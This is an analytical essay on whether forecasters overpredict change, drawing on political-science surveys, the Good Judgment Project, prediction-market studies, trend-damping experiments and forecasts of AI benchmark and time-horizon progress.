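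Experts answered only six of the index questions in the July 2026 survey, so their forecasts cannot be scored on the 11 events. One of the six was whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede after the November midterm elections. The corrected expert forecast was 14% and the Metaculus forecast was 17%, while three AI systems gave forecasts between 26% and 42%.

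The early results favoured the lower figures. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), published six days after the vote, the political scientist Frances Lee reported that losing candidates had so far conceded and that Trump had accepted the results. The closest races were still undecided. Lee had predicted in September that the elections would follow normal patterns, and afterwards concluded that her prediction had been too cautious. For example, Republicans in North Carolina had redrawn the state's districts to win 11 of its 14 House seats, but Democrats were on course to hold 10. In *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, Langfitt (2026) found other political scientists who shared Lee's view.

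Outside forecasters can also be too pessimistic. Metaculus users expected experts to rate American democracy at 50 at the end of 2025, and the AI system Mantic expected 52. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that the actual rating was 60, and that it fell to 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January. The experts had made a similar error in predicting their own ratings. In February 2025 they expected to give a rating of 47 in 2027, but by July 2026 their rating had risen from 55 to 60.

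### When conditions change

The correction assumes that the future will resemble 2020–2024, the years used to fit the curve. About 22% of the bad events happened in that period. If bad events become more common, the correction will lower forecasts too far.

The size of this error is easy to calculate if experts remain as good as before at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The corrected odds should rise in proportion to the odds of an average event in the set. If 30% of events happen, the average odds rise from 0.28 to 0.43, so the odds in every forecast should be multiplied by about 1.5.

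| Share of bad events that happen | What a median of 50% should become | What a median of 70% should become |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 14% | 41% |
| 30% | 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 37% | 71% |

If half of the events happened, the experts' uncorrected 70% would be almost exactly right, and a reader who relied on the old curve would badly underestimate the danger. The adjustment would be smaller if experts noticed the change and raised their own forecasts.

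It is hard to tell whether conditions have changed that much. Experts' average rating of American democracy had never been below 60 before 2025 and fell to 53 in April of that year, but these ratings come from the same experts whose pessimism is in question. The index's figure of 11 out of 37 events is more objective, but it comes from a different set of questions, so it can't safely be compared with the earlier 22%. Refitting the curve as the outcomes of new events become known will help, but slowly, because the first four surveys with forecasts supplied only 69 usable events.

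The curve also applies only to the kinds of forecast it was built from. In July 2026 experts estimated, on average, a 27% chance that if a losing candidate for governor or the Senate refused to concede, the winner would not take office by the end of January 2027. Bright Line Watch believes this is probably too high but has no record of similar forecasts to correct it with.

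## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Nearly all the events in Bright Line Watch's surveys were bad, so the surveys cannot show whether experts overestimate bad events in particular or change in general. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets cover a wider mix of questions, many about events that are neither good nor bad. On many of their short-term questions, people expected too much change, and a forecaster who leaned towards the status quo would usually have scored better. The improvement is often small, though, and does not hold for some kinds of question.

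### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran four forecasting tournaments of about nine months each. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers and others, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. According to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, the project gathered more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

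*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project worked. The volunteers were mostly American men, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. They chose which questions to answer, entered a probability for each on a website, and could change it until the question closed, which took 102 days on average. The project paid them a fixed sum for taking part, so the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard. It randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. After each season it moved the top 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters.

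The project scored forecasts on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared error in the probability given to the event happening plus the squared error in the probability given to it not happening. A forecaster who gives an event 90% scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Answering 50% always scores 0.5. Halving these scores converts them to the modern 0-to-1 scale for yes-or-no questions.

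In the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month, untrained people working alone scored an average of 0.39 in the middle two weeks, and superforecasters scored an average of 0.19. Some experts had told the project that its top forecasters would prove to have been lucky, but *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the superforecasters showed no decline from one year to the next.

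### Why questions in the news invite overestimates

People usually write a forecasting question about an event because newspapers are already discussing it. The coverage makes the event easier to imagine, so it seems more probable. The question also offers two answers, which tempts people to start near 50%. One of the project's volunteers made these points in autumn 2012 in *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* and advised others to "favor the status quo". The idea came from a blog post by another participant, Paul Hewitt, who had noticed that a forecaster could beat most others this way. Hewitt's evidence was hard to interpret because he had been betting play money in a market, and his results did not translate neatly into probabilities.

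One question in the first season asked whether Marine Le Pen would cease to be a candidate for president of France before 10 April 2012. Candidates need the signatures of 500 elected officials, and Le Pen's party, the National Front, regularly reported trouble collecting them. Someone who had read only those reports might have said 50%. A forecaster who starts from a base rate would look at how often the party had failed to get enough signatures. It had failed once, in 1981, in the six presidential elections it had tried to enter since 1974, or 17% of the time. Six elections are a small sample, but people who run for president seldom give up before the vote, which also supports a low figure.

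Le Pen stayed in the race. A forecast of 17% therefore scored 0.06 and a forecast of 50% scored 0.50. If the signatures had fallen short, the 17% would have scored 1.39. A single result proves little, but if 17% was the right probability, the person who said so could expect a score of 0.28, a little over half that of the person who said 50%. (The volunteer did well on this question but credited being French.)

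Another question was whether any government force would gain control of the Somali town of Kismayo before 1 November 2012. The militant group al-Shabaab had held the town for years, so the status-quo answer was "No", but Kenyan and Somali troops took it about a month before the deadline. The volunteer gives this as a counterexample to the advice, and adds that it was hard to say which past cases to compare it with. The militants' long hold on Kismayo suggested that they would keep it, but the record of other towns that the advancing troops had reached would have been a better guide.

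The status quo can also be a trend. Some of the volunteer's teammates gave a 75% chance that the United Nations would register more than 250,000 Syrian refugees by April 2013. The count was then rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day, and it passed 250,000 six months early. The teammates may have thought that 75% was cautious, but it implied a one in four chance that the flow of refugees would more or less stop. In that case the forecast of no change was the one that extended the rise. (People who forecast AI progress face the same difficulty.)

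Past data make a base rate easier to find. In late September 2012 the project asked how much the United Nations' food price index would change that month. The index had moved by 3% or more in four of the previous dozen or so months, so the volunteer put the chance of a smaller change at about two thirds. The volunteer then adjusted this base rate for reports of a drought in the United States, moving 10 percentage points from falls to rises. The final forecast gave its highest probability, 35%, to a rise of less than 3%, which is what happened.

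### An hour of training

The project tested whether it could teach people to forecast in this way. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial that ran through all four tournaments. The training took no more than an hour at the start of the season, and most forecasters who returned the next year stayed in the same group.

The training module had two versions in the first year. One taught probability, including base rates, and the other taught people to think through scenarios. The project combined them the next year. From the third year, the module taught ten principles, whose initials spell CHAMPS KNOW. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used when they explained a forecast, so Chang and colleagues could compare the scores associated with each principle.

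| Letter | Principle | Average score of forecasts that cited it (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: look at how often similar events have happened | 0.17 |
| H | Hunt for the right information | 0.38 |
| A | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate | 0.44 |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models | 0.26 |
| P | Post-mortem analysis | 1.04 |
| S | Select the right questions to answer | 0.26 |
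| K | Know the power players and their preferences | 0.36 |
| N | Norms and protocols of institutions | 0.44 |
| O | Other perspectives should inform forecasts | 0.63 |
| W | Wildcards, accidents and black swans | 0.40 |

The trained forecasters were more accurate in every year.

| Year | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 (probability), 0.38 (scenarios) | 10% and 11% |
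| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 6% to 11%, which leaves out the second year's 12%. On the modern scale, the first-year gain was modest, from 0.21 to 0.19, but it lasted for months and required less than an hour of each person's time. The political scientists in Bright Line Watch's surveys scored 0.20 on the modern scale, about the same as the project's volunteers, though on different questions.

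Chang and colleagues counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions in the year, which weakens the benefit of random assignment. In the first year that left 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups, though all three groups had probably started at about the same size. If it was mainly the weaker trained forecasters who gave up, training would look more effective than it was. But Mellers and colleagues kept nearly all the first-year forecasters in their analysis, and training still helped.

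Comparison classes were the only principle clearly linked to better scores. Models and question selection were also associated with better scores, but those differences could be due to chance once Chang and colleagues considered all ten principles together. Forecasters who cited post-mortems did badly, probably because people examine their reasoning after a forecast has gone wrong. These results don't show that looking up base rates caused the improvement. Trained forecasters cited comparison classes in only about 9% of their explanations, and they may have done so mainly on questions where the past was an unusually good guide. Chang and colleagues recommend testing the principles by teaching them separately to different groups.

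No letter in CHAMPS KNOW stands for status-quo bias or negativity bias. The scenario training did warn people against "overpredicting change", which is roughly the opposite of status-quo bias. Comparison classes also work against overpredicting change when the event has been rare, while W, the reminder about accidents and surprises, could encourage it. A base rate should also help someone who overestimates a danger because it is frightening, since the count of past accidents does not depend on how bad they were. The trial cannot confirm this, because Chang and colleagues averaged scores over all the questions a person answered and did not separate the bad events from the rest.

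### What good calibration can hide

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers and found that the volunteers were well calibrated, overconfident by only about 3%. An hour of training halved their overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1%.

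A test of confidence cannot rule out that the volunteers expected too much change. Confidence here is the probability people give to the answer they favour. Suppose a forecaster gives half of all events a 30% chance when only 10% of them happen, and the other half a 60% chance when 40% happen. On the first half, the forecaster favours "No" with 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. On the second half, the forecaster favours "Yes" with 60% confidence and is right 40% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 65%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, although every forecast was 20 points too high.

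*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* explains that averaging many judges' forecasts does not always remove their tendency to overestimate rare events and avoid figures near 0% and 100%. The project's statisticians partly corrected for this by pushing the averages away from 50%. Tetlock and colleagues credit this and the other statistical methods with an extra gain of 35% over a simple average, compared with about 10% each for recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets.

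The correction acts on the odds. If it squares them, for example, a 20% forecast, with odds of 0.25, becomes about 6%, with odds of 0.0625. This would move most forecasts of unlikely changes closer to the status quo. But 50% stays at 50%, and 60% rises to 69%. The correction would have made some of the political scientists' forecasts worse, since they were most mistaken about events they thought slightly more likely than not.

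### Small and frequent changes of mind

Forecasters can favour the status quo in the world and still revise their own forecasts often. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied more than 400,000 of the project's forecasts and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. The less accurate ones tended to re-enter their existing figure or to change it rarely and by a lot. In an example from the paper, a forecaster puts the chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power by a certain date at 25%, raises it to 45% and then cuts it to 9%, an average change of 28 points. Someone who moves that far each time is probably overreacting to the latest news.

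People who made small changes to their forecasts were more accurate from their first forecast on a question, while people who made frequent changes improved as the question went on. Training also made changes smaller, which accounted for part of its effect on accuracy. But small changes may be more a sign of skill than a cause of it, because someone whose first forecast is good has little reason to move far from it.

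Forecasts of whether something will happen by a deadline often need small changes even when there is no news. If an event has a 2% chance of happening in any month and the question stays open for ten months, the right forecast is 18% at the start, 10% when five months remain and 2% in the last month. A forecaster who entered 18% on the first day and never updated it would greatly overestimate the chance of the event by the end. Tetlock and colleagues report that reacting too little to news was a bigger problem in the tournament than reacting too much.

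### How often "Yes" wins, and what it costs

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A "Yes" contract that costs 30 cents implies a 30% chance, and someone else pays 70 cents for the opposing "No" contract. Two of the largest markets are Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange, and Polymarket, an online market whose users pay in a digital currency.

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*. They separated markets about a named person or company, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, from markets about share indices, cryptocurrency prices or economic statistics. In the first group, traders who accepted a posted offer bought "Yes" 60.9% of the time, but only 32.5% of the contracts resolved "Yes". In the second group, the figures were 56.3% and 39.1%.

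Those figures do not prove that "Yes" buyers paid too much. As Edelstein (2026) explains in *Better To Bet On 'No' In Order To Win Money At Kalshi*, a bet that wins a third of the time can be a good one if the price is low enough. Suppose 100 people each buy a "Yes" contract and 32 of the contracts pay out $1. Together, the buyers gain $7 if each contract cost 25 cents, but lose $8 if each cost 40 cents.

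The share of Polymarket markets that resolve "No" also proves little, because it depends on how the site divides up its questions. A question with several possible answers becomes a group of separate yes-or-no markets, of which often only one can resolve "Yes". The Polymarket data used in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) include 19,962 weather markets in 2,576 groups. If exactly one market in each group resolves "Yes", 87% of the markets resolve "No", even if every price is perfect. Someone who always bet on "No" at those prices would win most of the time but make no money on average.

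Bartlett and O'Hara tested for mispricing by comparing what traders paid for "Yes" with how often it won at that price. They used the average price over the first 80% of each market's trading, before the outcome became obvious, and weighted every market equally. In the named markets, "Yes" cost on average 4.5 percentage points more than its win rate justified. The excess appeared at every price level and was largest in the middle. Contracts that cost between 40 and 50 cents paid out only 37% of the time. In the broad markets, the average excess was 0.2 points.

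Bartlett and O'Hara also cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on whether somebody would say a particular word or phrase. "Yes" contracts priced at 50 cents paid out about 40% of the time. Edelstein, writing about an earlier version of the study, reported that contracts priced at around 46 cents paid out 21% of the time, but the July 2026 version supports a much smaller error.

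The overpricing has increased as the exchange has grown. Before late 2024, people who bought "Yes" or "No" in the named markets did about as well as chance would predict, but by early 2026 they were losing far more often. Selling "Yes" in every named market would have earned $9.91 million before fees, which ought to attract sellers who would push the price down. One deterrent is that some buyers have inside information, and anyone who sells them "Yes" for 57 cents loses 43 cents. In the Bezos market, however, members of a fraternity who had heard about the family's plans from Bezos's stepson bought "No", and the price of "Yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30.

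Negativity bias is an unlikely cause of this overpricing, because most traders have little to fear from Bezos attending a football game or an executive saying a phrase. Traders also overestimate good outcomes. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) compares markets on whether people will achieve their own goals with other people's markets on outside events. By nearly every measure of price, traders overestimated the probability of "Yes" by 2.2 to 4.8 points more in the markets on personal goals. The exception was the opening price, at which the goals succeeded slightly more often than comparable events. If people overestimate welcome events, harmless events and threats to democracy alike, a tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever a question asks about explains more of the evidence than a special fear of bad outcomes.

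Correcting an error of this size improves accuracy only a little. If a group of forecasts is too high by the same amount, subtracting that amount lowers the average Brier score by its square. The reduction is 0.045², or 0.002 on the modern scale, for the named markets, and about 0.05 for the political scientists, whose forecasts were 23 points too high. Leaning towards the status quo therefore helps most when people's forecasts are far from it.

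### Where betting on "No" would fail

Other studies of prices find errors that lowering every "Yes" price would not correct, and some find no consistent error. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices in political markets were too close to 50%. Political events that traders thought unlikely happened less often than the prices implied, and events they thought likely happened more often. Lowering every "Yes" price would therefore make a 20% forecast more accurate but an 80% forecast less accurate.

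Gamblers have long shown a related error, the favourite–longshot bias: they pay too much for unlikely outcomes and slightly too little for likely ones. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found it in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, although prices became more accurate as markets neared their close. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it on Polymarket, in 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent, and those bought for 90 cents or more earned 0.8 cents per dollar.

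The 19% loss came from only a small misjudgement of the chances. The cheap contracts cost 1.2 cents on average and paid out a little under 1% of the time. Cheap contracts also include "No" on an event that almost everyone expects, so the loss is not evidence that people expect too much change. It looks more like the overweighting of small chances that Tversky and Kahneman found in the laboratory.

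The size and even the direction of the Polymarket result depend on how one averages the trades. Counting every dollar equally gives the loss of 19%, with a margin of error wide enough to include a gain of 8%. Counting every market equally gives a loss of 6%. Counting every group of related markets equally gives a gain of 4%, because the groups with many markets did worst and count for less this way.

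| Polymarket category | Return on purchases below 10 cents, each market counted equally | Return, each dollar counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |

Only the losses in politics and crypto are clear by both measures. The gains in sports could be due to chance, but they fit other findings. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that betting on American baseball and ice hockey has shown the reverse bias, with longshots underpriced. In weather markets, public forecasts improve steadily until the day's temperature peaks. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) suggests that the bias can change as these forecasts improve.

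A market price can be consistently too high without reflecting a false belief. Manski showed that a market price does not reveal the traders' average belief when they differ in their opinions or in their taste for risk. Some traders may enjoy betting on long shots, as lottery players do. Tournaments avoid this problem because the Brier score gives volunteers no reason to report a probability they don't believe.

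## Forecasts of AI progress

People in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets often expected too much change, but with AI they have more often expected too little. In 2022, some of the world's most accurate forecasters gave an average probability of less than 10% to four AI results that happened within three years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They answered 172 questions, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute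 published the scores that September, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises them.

Four of the questions were about AI. Three concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

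| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were related, since the same advances in language models raised all the scores. The superforecasters may therefore have made one large mistake about AI, which the institute counted four times. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Even with related outcomes, a forecaster who gives the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance can give all four together at most 2.3%.

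The same people were too hopeful about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

### How forecasters can underestimate AI and still lose to a no-change forecast

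Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule must have done badly on AI, but only a few of the questions were about AI. Many of the others concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly.

A simplified example with yes-or-no questions shows how these results can be consistent. Suppose that each of 38 questions asks whether some large change will occur, and that only the four AI changes do. The no-change forecast gives every question 0%, so it scores 1 on each AI question and 0 on the rest, for an average Brier score of 0.105. A forecaster who gives the AI changes 10% scores better on those four, at 0.81 each. If the same forecaster gives the other 34 changes 15%, the small errors on those questions cancel that advantage, and the average is also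 0.105. With 20% on the other 34, the average is 0.121, worse than the no-change forecast.

Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, with a gap of at most 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. One reason may be that experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which brought them closer to the truth on AI but further from it on hydrogen and carbon capture. The overall comparison therefore depended on the mix of questions, and a larger share on AI would have favoured the experts.

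The forecasters did have skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend line.

### Flattening a steep trend

Status-quo bias is the obvious explanation for forecasts of AI progress that were too low. Psychologists have a more specific one, trend damping, in which people shown a rising line usually predict that it will keep rising, but less steeply. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) reports three experiments on why people do this.

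In the first experiment, online participants saw graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and predicted the next eight. Each person did this for 20 graphs, and Harvey and Reimers analysed the forecasts of 662 people. For steep curves, the forecasts fell below the true continuation, and the shortfall grew with each period. For the shallowest curves, people predicted too much growth. Both errors were larger when the points on the graph were more scattered.

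The second experiment, which used straight lines and paid people for accuracy, produced the same pattern. Some participants saw mostly shallow lines and others mostly steep ones, but both groups saw two of the same lines. People predicted steeper growth for those two lines if the others they had seen were steep. In the third experiment, each of the 965 people whose forecasts Harvey and Reimers analysed saw only one graph. They still flattened straight and accelerating trends, and slightly exaggerated trends that were levelling off.

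These results rule out two explanations. If people started from the last point and adjusted too little, which is close to a status-quo bias, they would flatten shallow trends as well as steep ones. If they were only averaging the graphs in front of them, they would make no error when shown a single graph. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people expect growth at about the rate they are used to, and so expect steeper growth to slow and shallower growth to speed up. Harvey and Reimers cite an older study by Gideon Keren in which Israelis, who had lived with high inflation, flattened the rise in food prices much less in their forecasts than Canadians did.

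Flattening is often good forecasting. Populations, tumours and sales of new products tend to grow quickly and then level off as they run out of room. Gardner and McKenzie built this into a statistical method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. In a simple version, the forecast for a point *h* years ahead is

latest value + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × latest yearly change,

where φ (phi) is a number from 0 to 1. If a score stands at 40 and rose by 10 in the last year, the forecast for three years ahead is 70 when φ is 1 and 59.5 when φ is 0.8. When φ is 0, it stays at 40. Setting φ to 1 therefore gives the trend line, and setting it to 0 gives the no-change forecast. Gardner and McKenzie tested their model on 1,001 real series and found that it forecast better than a straight trend, particularly far ahead.

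The formula also shows that flattening cannot be the tournament forecasters' only error. Someone who flattened every trend to the same degree would make forecasts between those of the two simple rules on every question, and so should beat at least the less accurate rule, but individual forecasters beat neither. Much of the remaining error was probably random, which would explain why taking the median forecast helped so much.

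### Three explanations for the low forecasts

A general status-quo bias should make people underestimate change in every field, so it does not fit forecasts that were too low for AI and too high for climate technology. (The advice to favour the status quo would have helped with carbon capture and hurt with the Olympiad.)

The habit that Harvey and Reimers found is a better explanation because it predicts both errors. AI scores were rising unusually fast and carbon capture was hardly growing, so people who expected a typical rate would forecast too little AI progress and too much carbon capture. This probably doesn't explain the whole error on carbon capture, since those forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. The forecasters may have trusted announced plans that companies then failed to carry out.

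A third possibility is that forecasters took their base rates from the wrong class of events. In 2022, no AI had ever won an Olympiad gold, so a forecaster who started from that record would have reached a lower figure than one who started from how quickly AI was improving on mathematics problems in general. This explanation fits the Olympiad question better than flattening does, because there was no rising trend in past medals to flatten.

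The tournament's forecasts of AI investment fit both flattening and a wrong base rate. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compares them with the estimates of the research group Epoch. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2030, and experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Over six years, growth of 11% a year does not quite double spending, while growth of 34% multiplies it nearly sixfold. Perhaps the forecasters knew the trend and doubted that it would last, or perhaps they were thinking of how research budgets normally grow. (Epoch's figures are also estimates, so they cannot settle who was right about 2030.)

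The scores are therefore evidence against a general status-quo bias, but they do not show whether forecasters flattened the trend or chose a bad base rate. Researchers could test this by giving forecasters a graph of past scores on an AI benchmark, labelled for some people and unlabelled for others. If forecasters flatten trends by habit, both groups would do so, whereas if they rely on beliefs about AI, the two groups' forecasts would differ.

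One remedy aimed at flattening is to plot data on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, lists a study by Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka, who found that a logarithmic display improved people's forecasts of exponential growth but didn't remove all their difficulties.

### Benchmarks and revenue

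Forecasters had also underestimated the speed of AI progress before the tournament. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, for each June from 2022 to 2025. The best system then solved 7% of the MATH problems, and forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly bold. A Google model came close to that in 2022, scoring 50.3%. On MMLU, the best score by June 2022 was about 68%, against a forecast of 57%. Forecasters had considered both results very unlikely.

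The forecasters had predicted a sevenfold improvement on the MATH benchmark, so they had not assumed that AI would stop improving. The improvement came sooner than they expected. Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done worse, but nobody had recorded the researchers' predictions in advance.

Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the second round went somewhat better. Forecasters at Hypermind, a forecasting company, gave a range for MATH that contained the true score. Their range for MMLU again missed the true score badly, although they forecast a month after Steinhardt and Metaculus and could read Steinhardt's predictions first. Steinhardt and Metaculus both did better on MMLU.

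By 2025, at least one group of forecasters had largely stopped underestimating progress on AI benchmarks. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 replies. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The last column of the table shows the predicted change divided by the actual change, so 1 is a perfect forecast and a lower figure means that respondents expected too little change.

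| Measure | When the survey was written | Median forecast | Outcome | Predicted ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
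| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but many respondents answered after OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%. A forecast of no change would have been wrong on all five benchmarks. The worst forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI concluded from respondents' explanations that some had not extended the existing trend, and that others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

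The revenue forecast was the largest underestimate. The survey's starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date by the end of that year, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct figure. The old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error, and growth of nearly five times in a year accounts for the rest. Respondents also expected public worry about technology to rise much more than it did, so they did not underestimate every kind of change.

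The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. (It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question could not be scored.) The average forecast was 52% and all three events happened, so pessimism, on the measure used for the political scientists, was minus 48 percentage points. Most of these respondents were worried about AI, with three-quarters giving at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Three linked events are very weak evidence, but they do not suggest that worried people always overestimate the next bad development.

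### An expert panel and a moving target

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI scientists, company leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* covers a late-2025 survey that asked people to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. That was only five problems out of 15, and earlier models had together solved three. The median forecast was still about five years too late, but such a small test exaggerates how suddenly AI improved.

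The panel's forecast for 2026 concerned a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the time people need (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The AI's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time. The 50% horizon is always longer, so a forecast of one cannot be scored against the other. GPT-5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

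When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is still the latest 80% figure in METR's log of measurements. That figure exceeded the public's forecast and was less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

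The panel expected growth to continue, but more slowly than in recent months. The best 80% horizon had risen from 25 minutes in August 2025 to 1.5 hours in April 2026, doubling about every four and a half months. That figure is approximate because METR changed its set of tasks in between. At that pace, the horizon would have reached a little over five hours by the end of 2026. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to the average pace since 2019. They may have extended the long trend and ignored the recent, steeper one.

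By November the pace had increased again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. That estimate is for 50% horizons, but METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. If the 80% horizon kept to this pace after May, it would be around 14 hours at the end of 2026, about four times what the experts and superforecasters predicted.

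The panel was forecasting the figure that METR would publish, so flaws in METR's measure do not excuse the panel's error, but they do affect what the figure means. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

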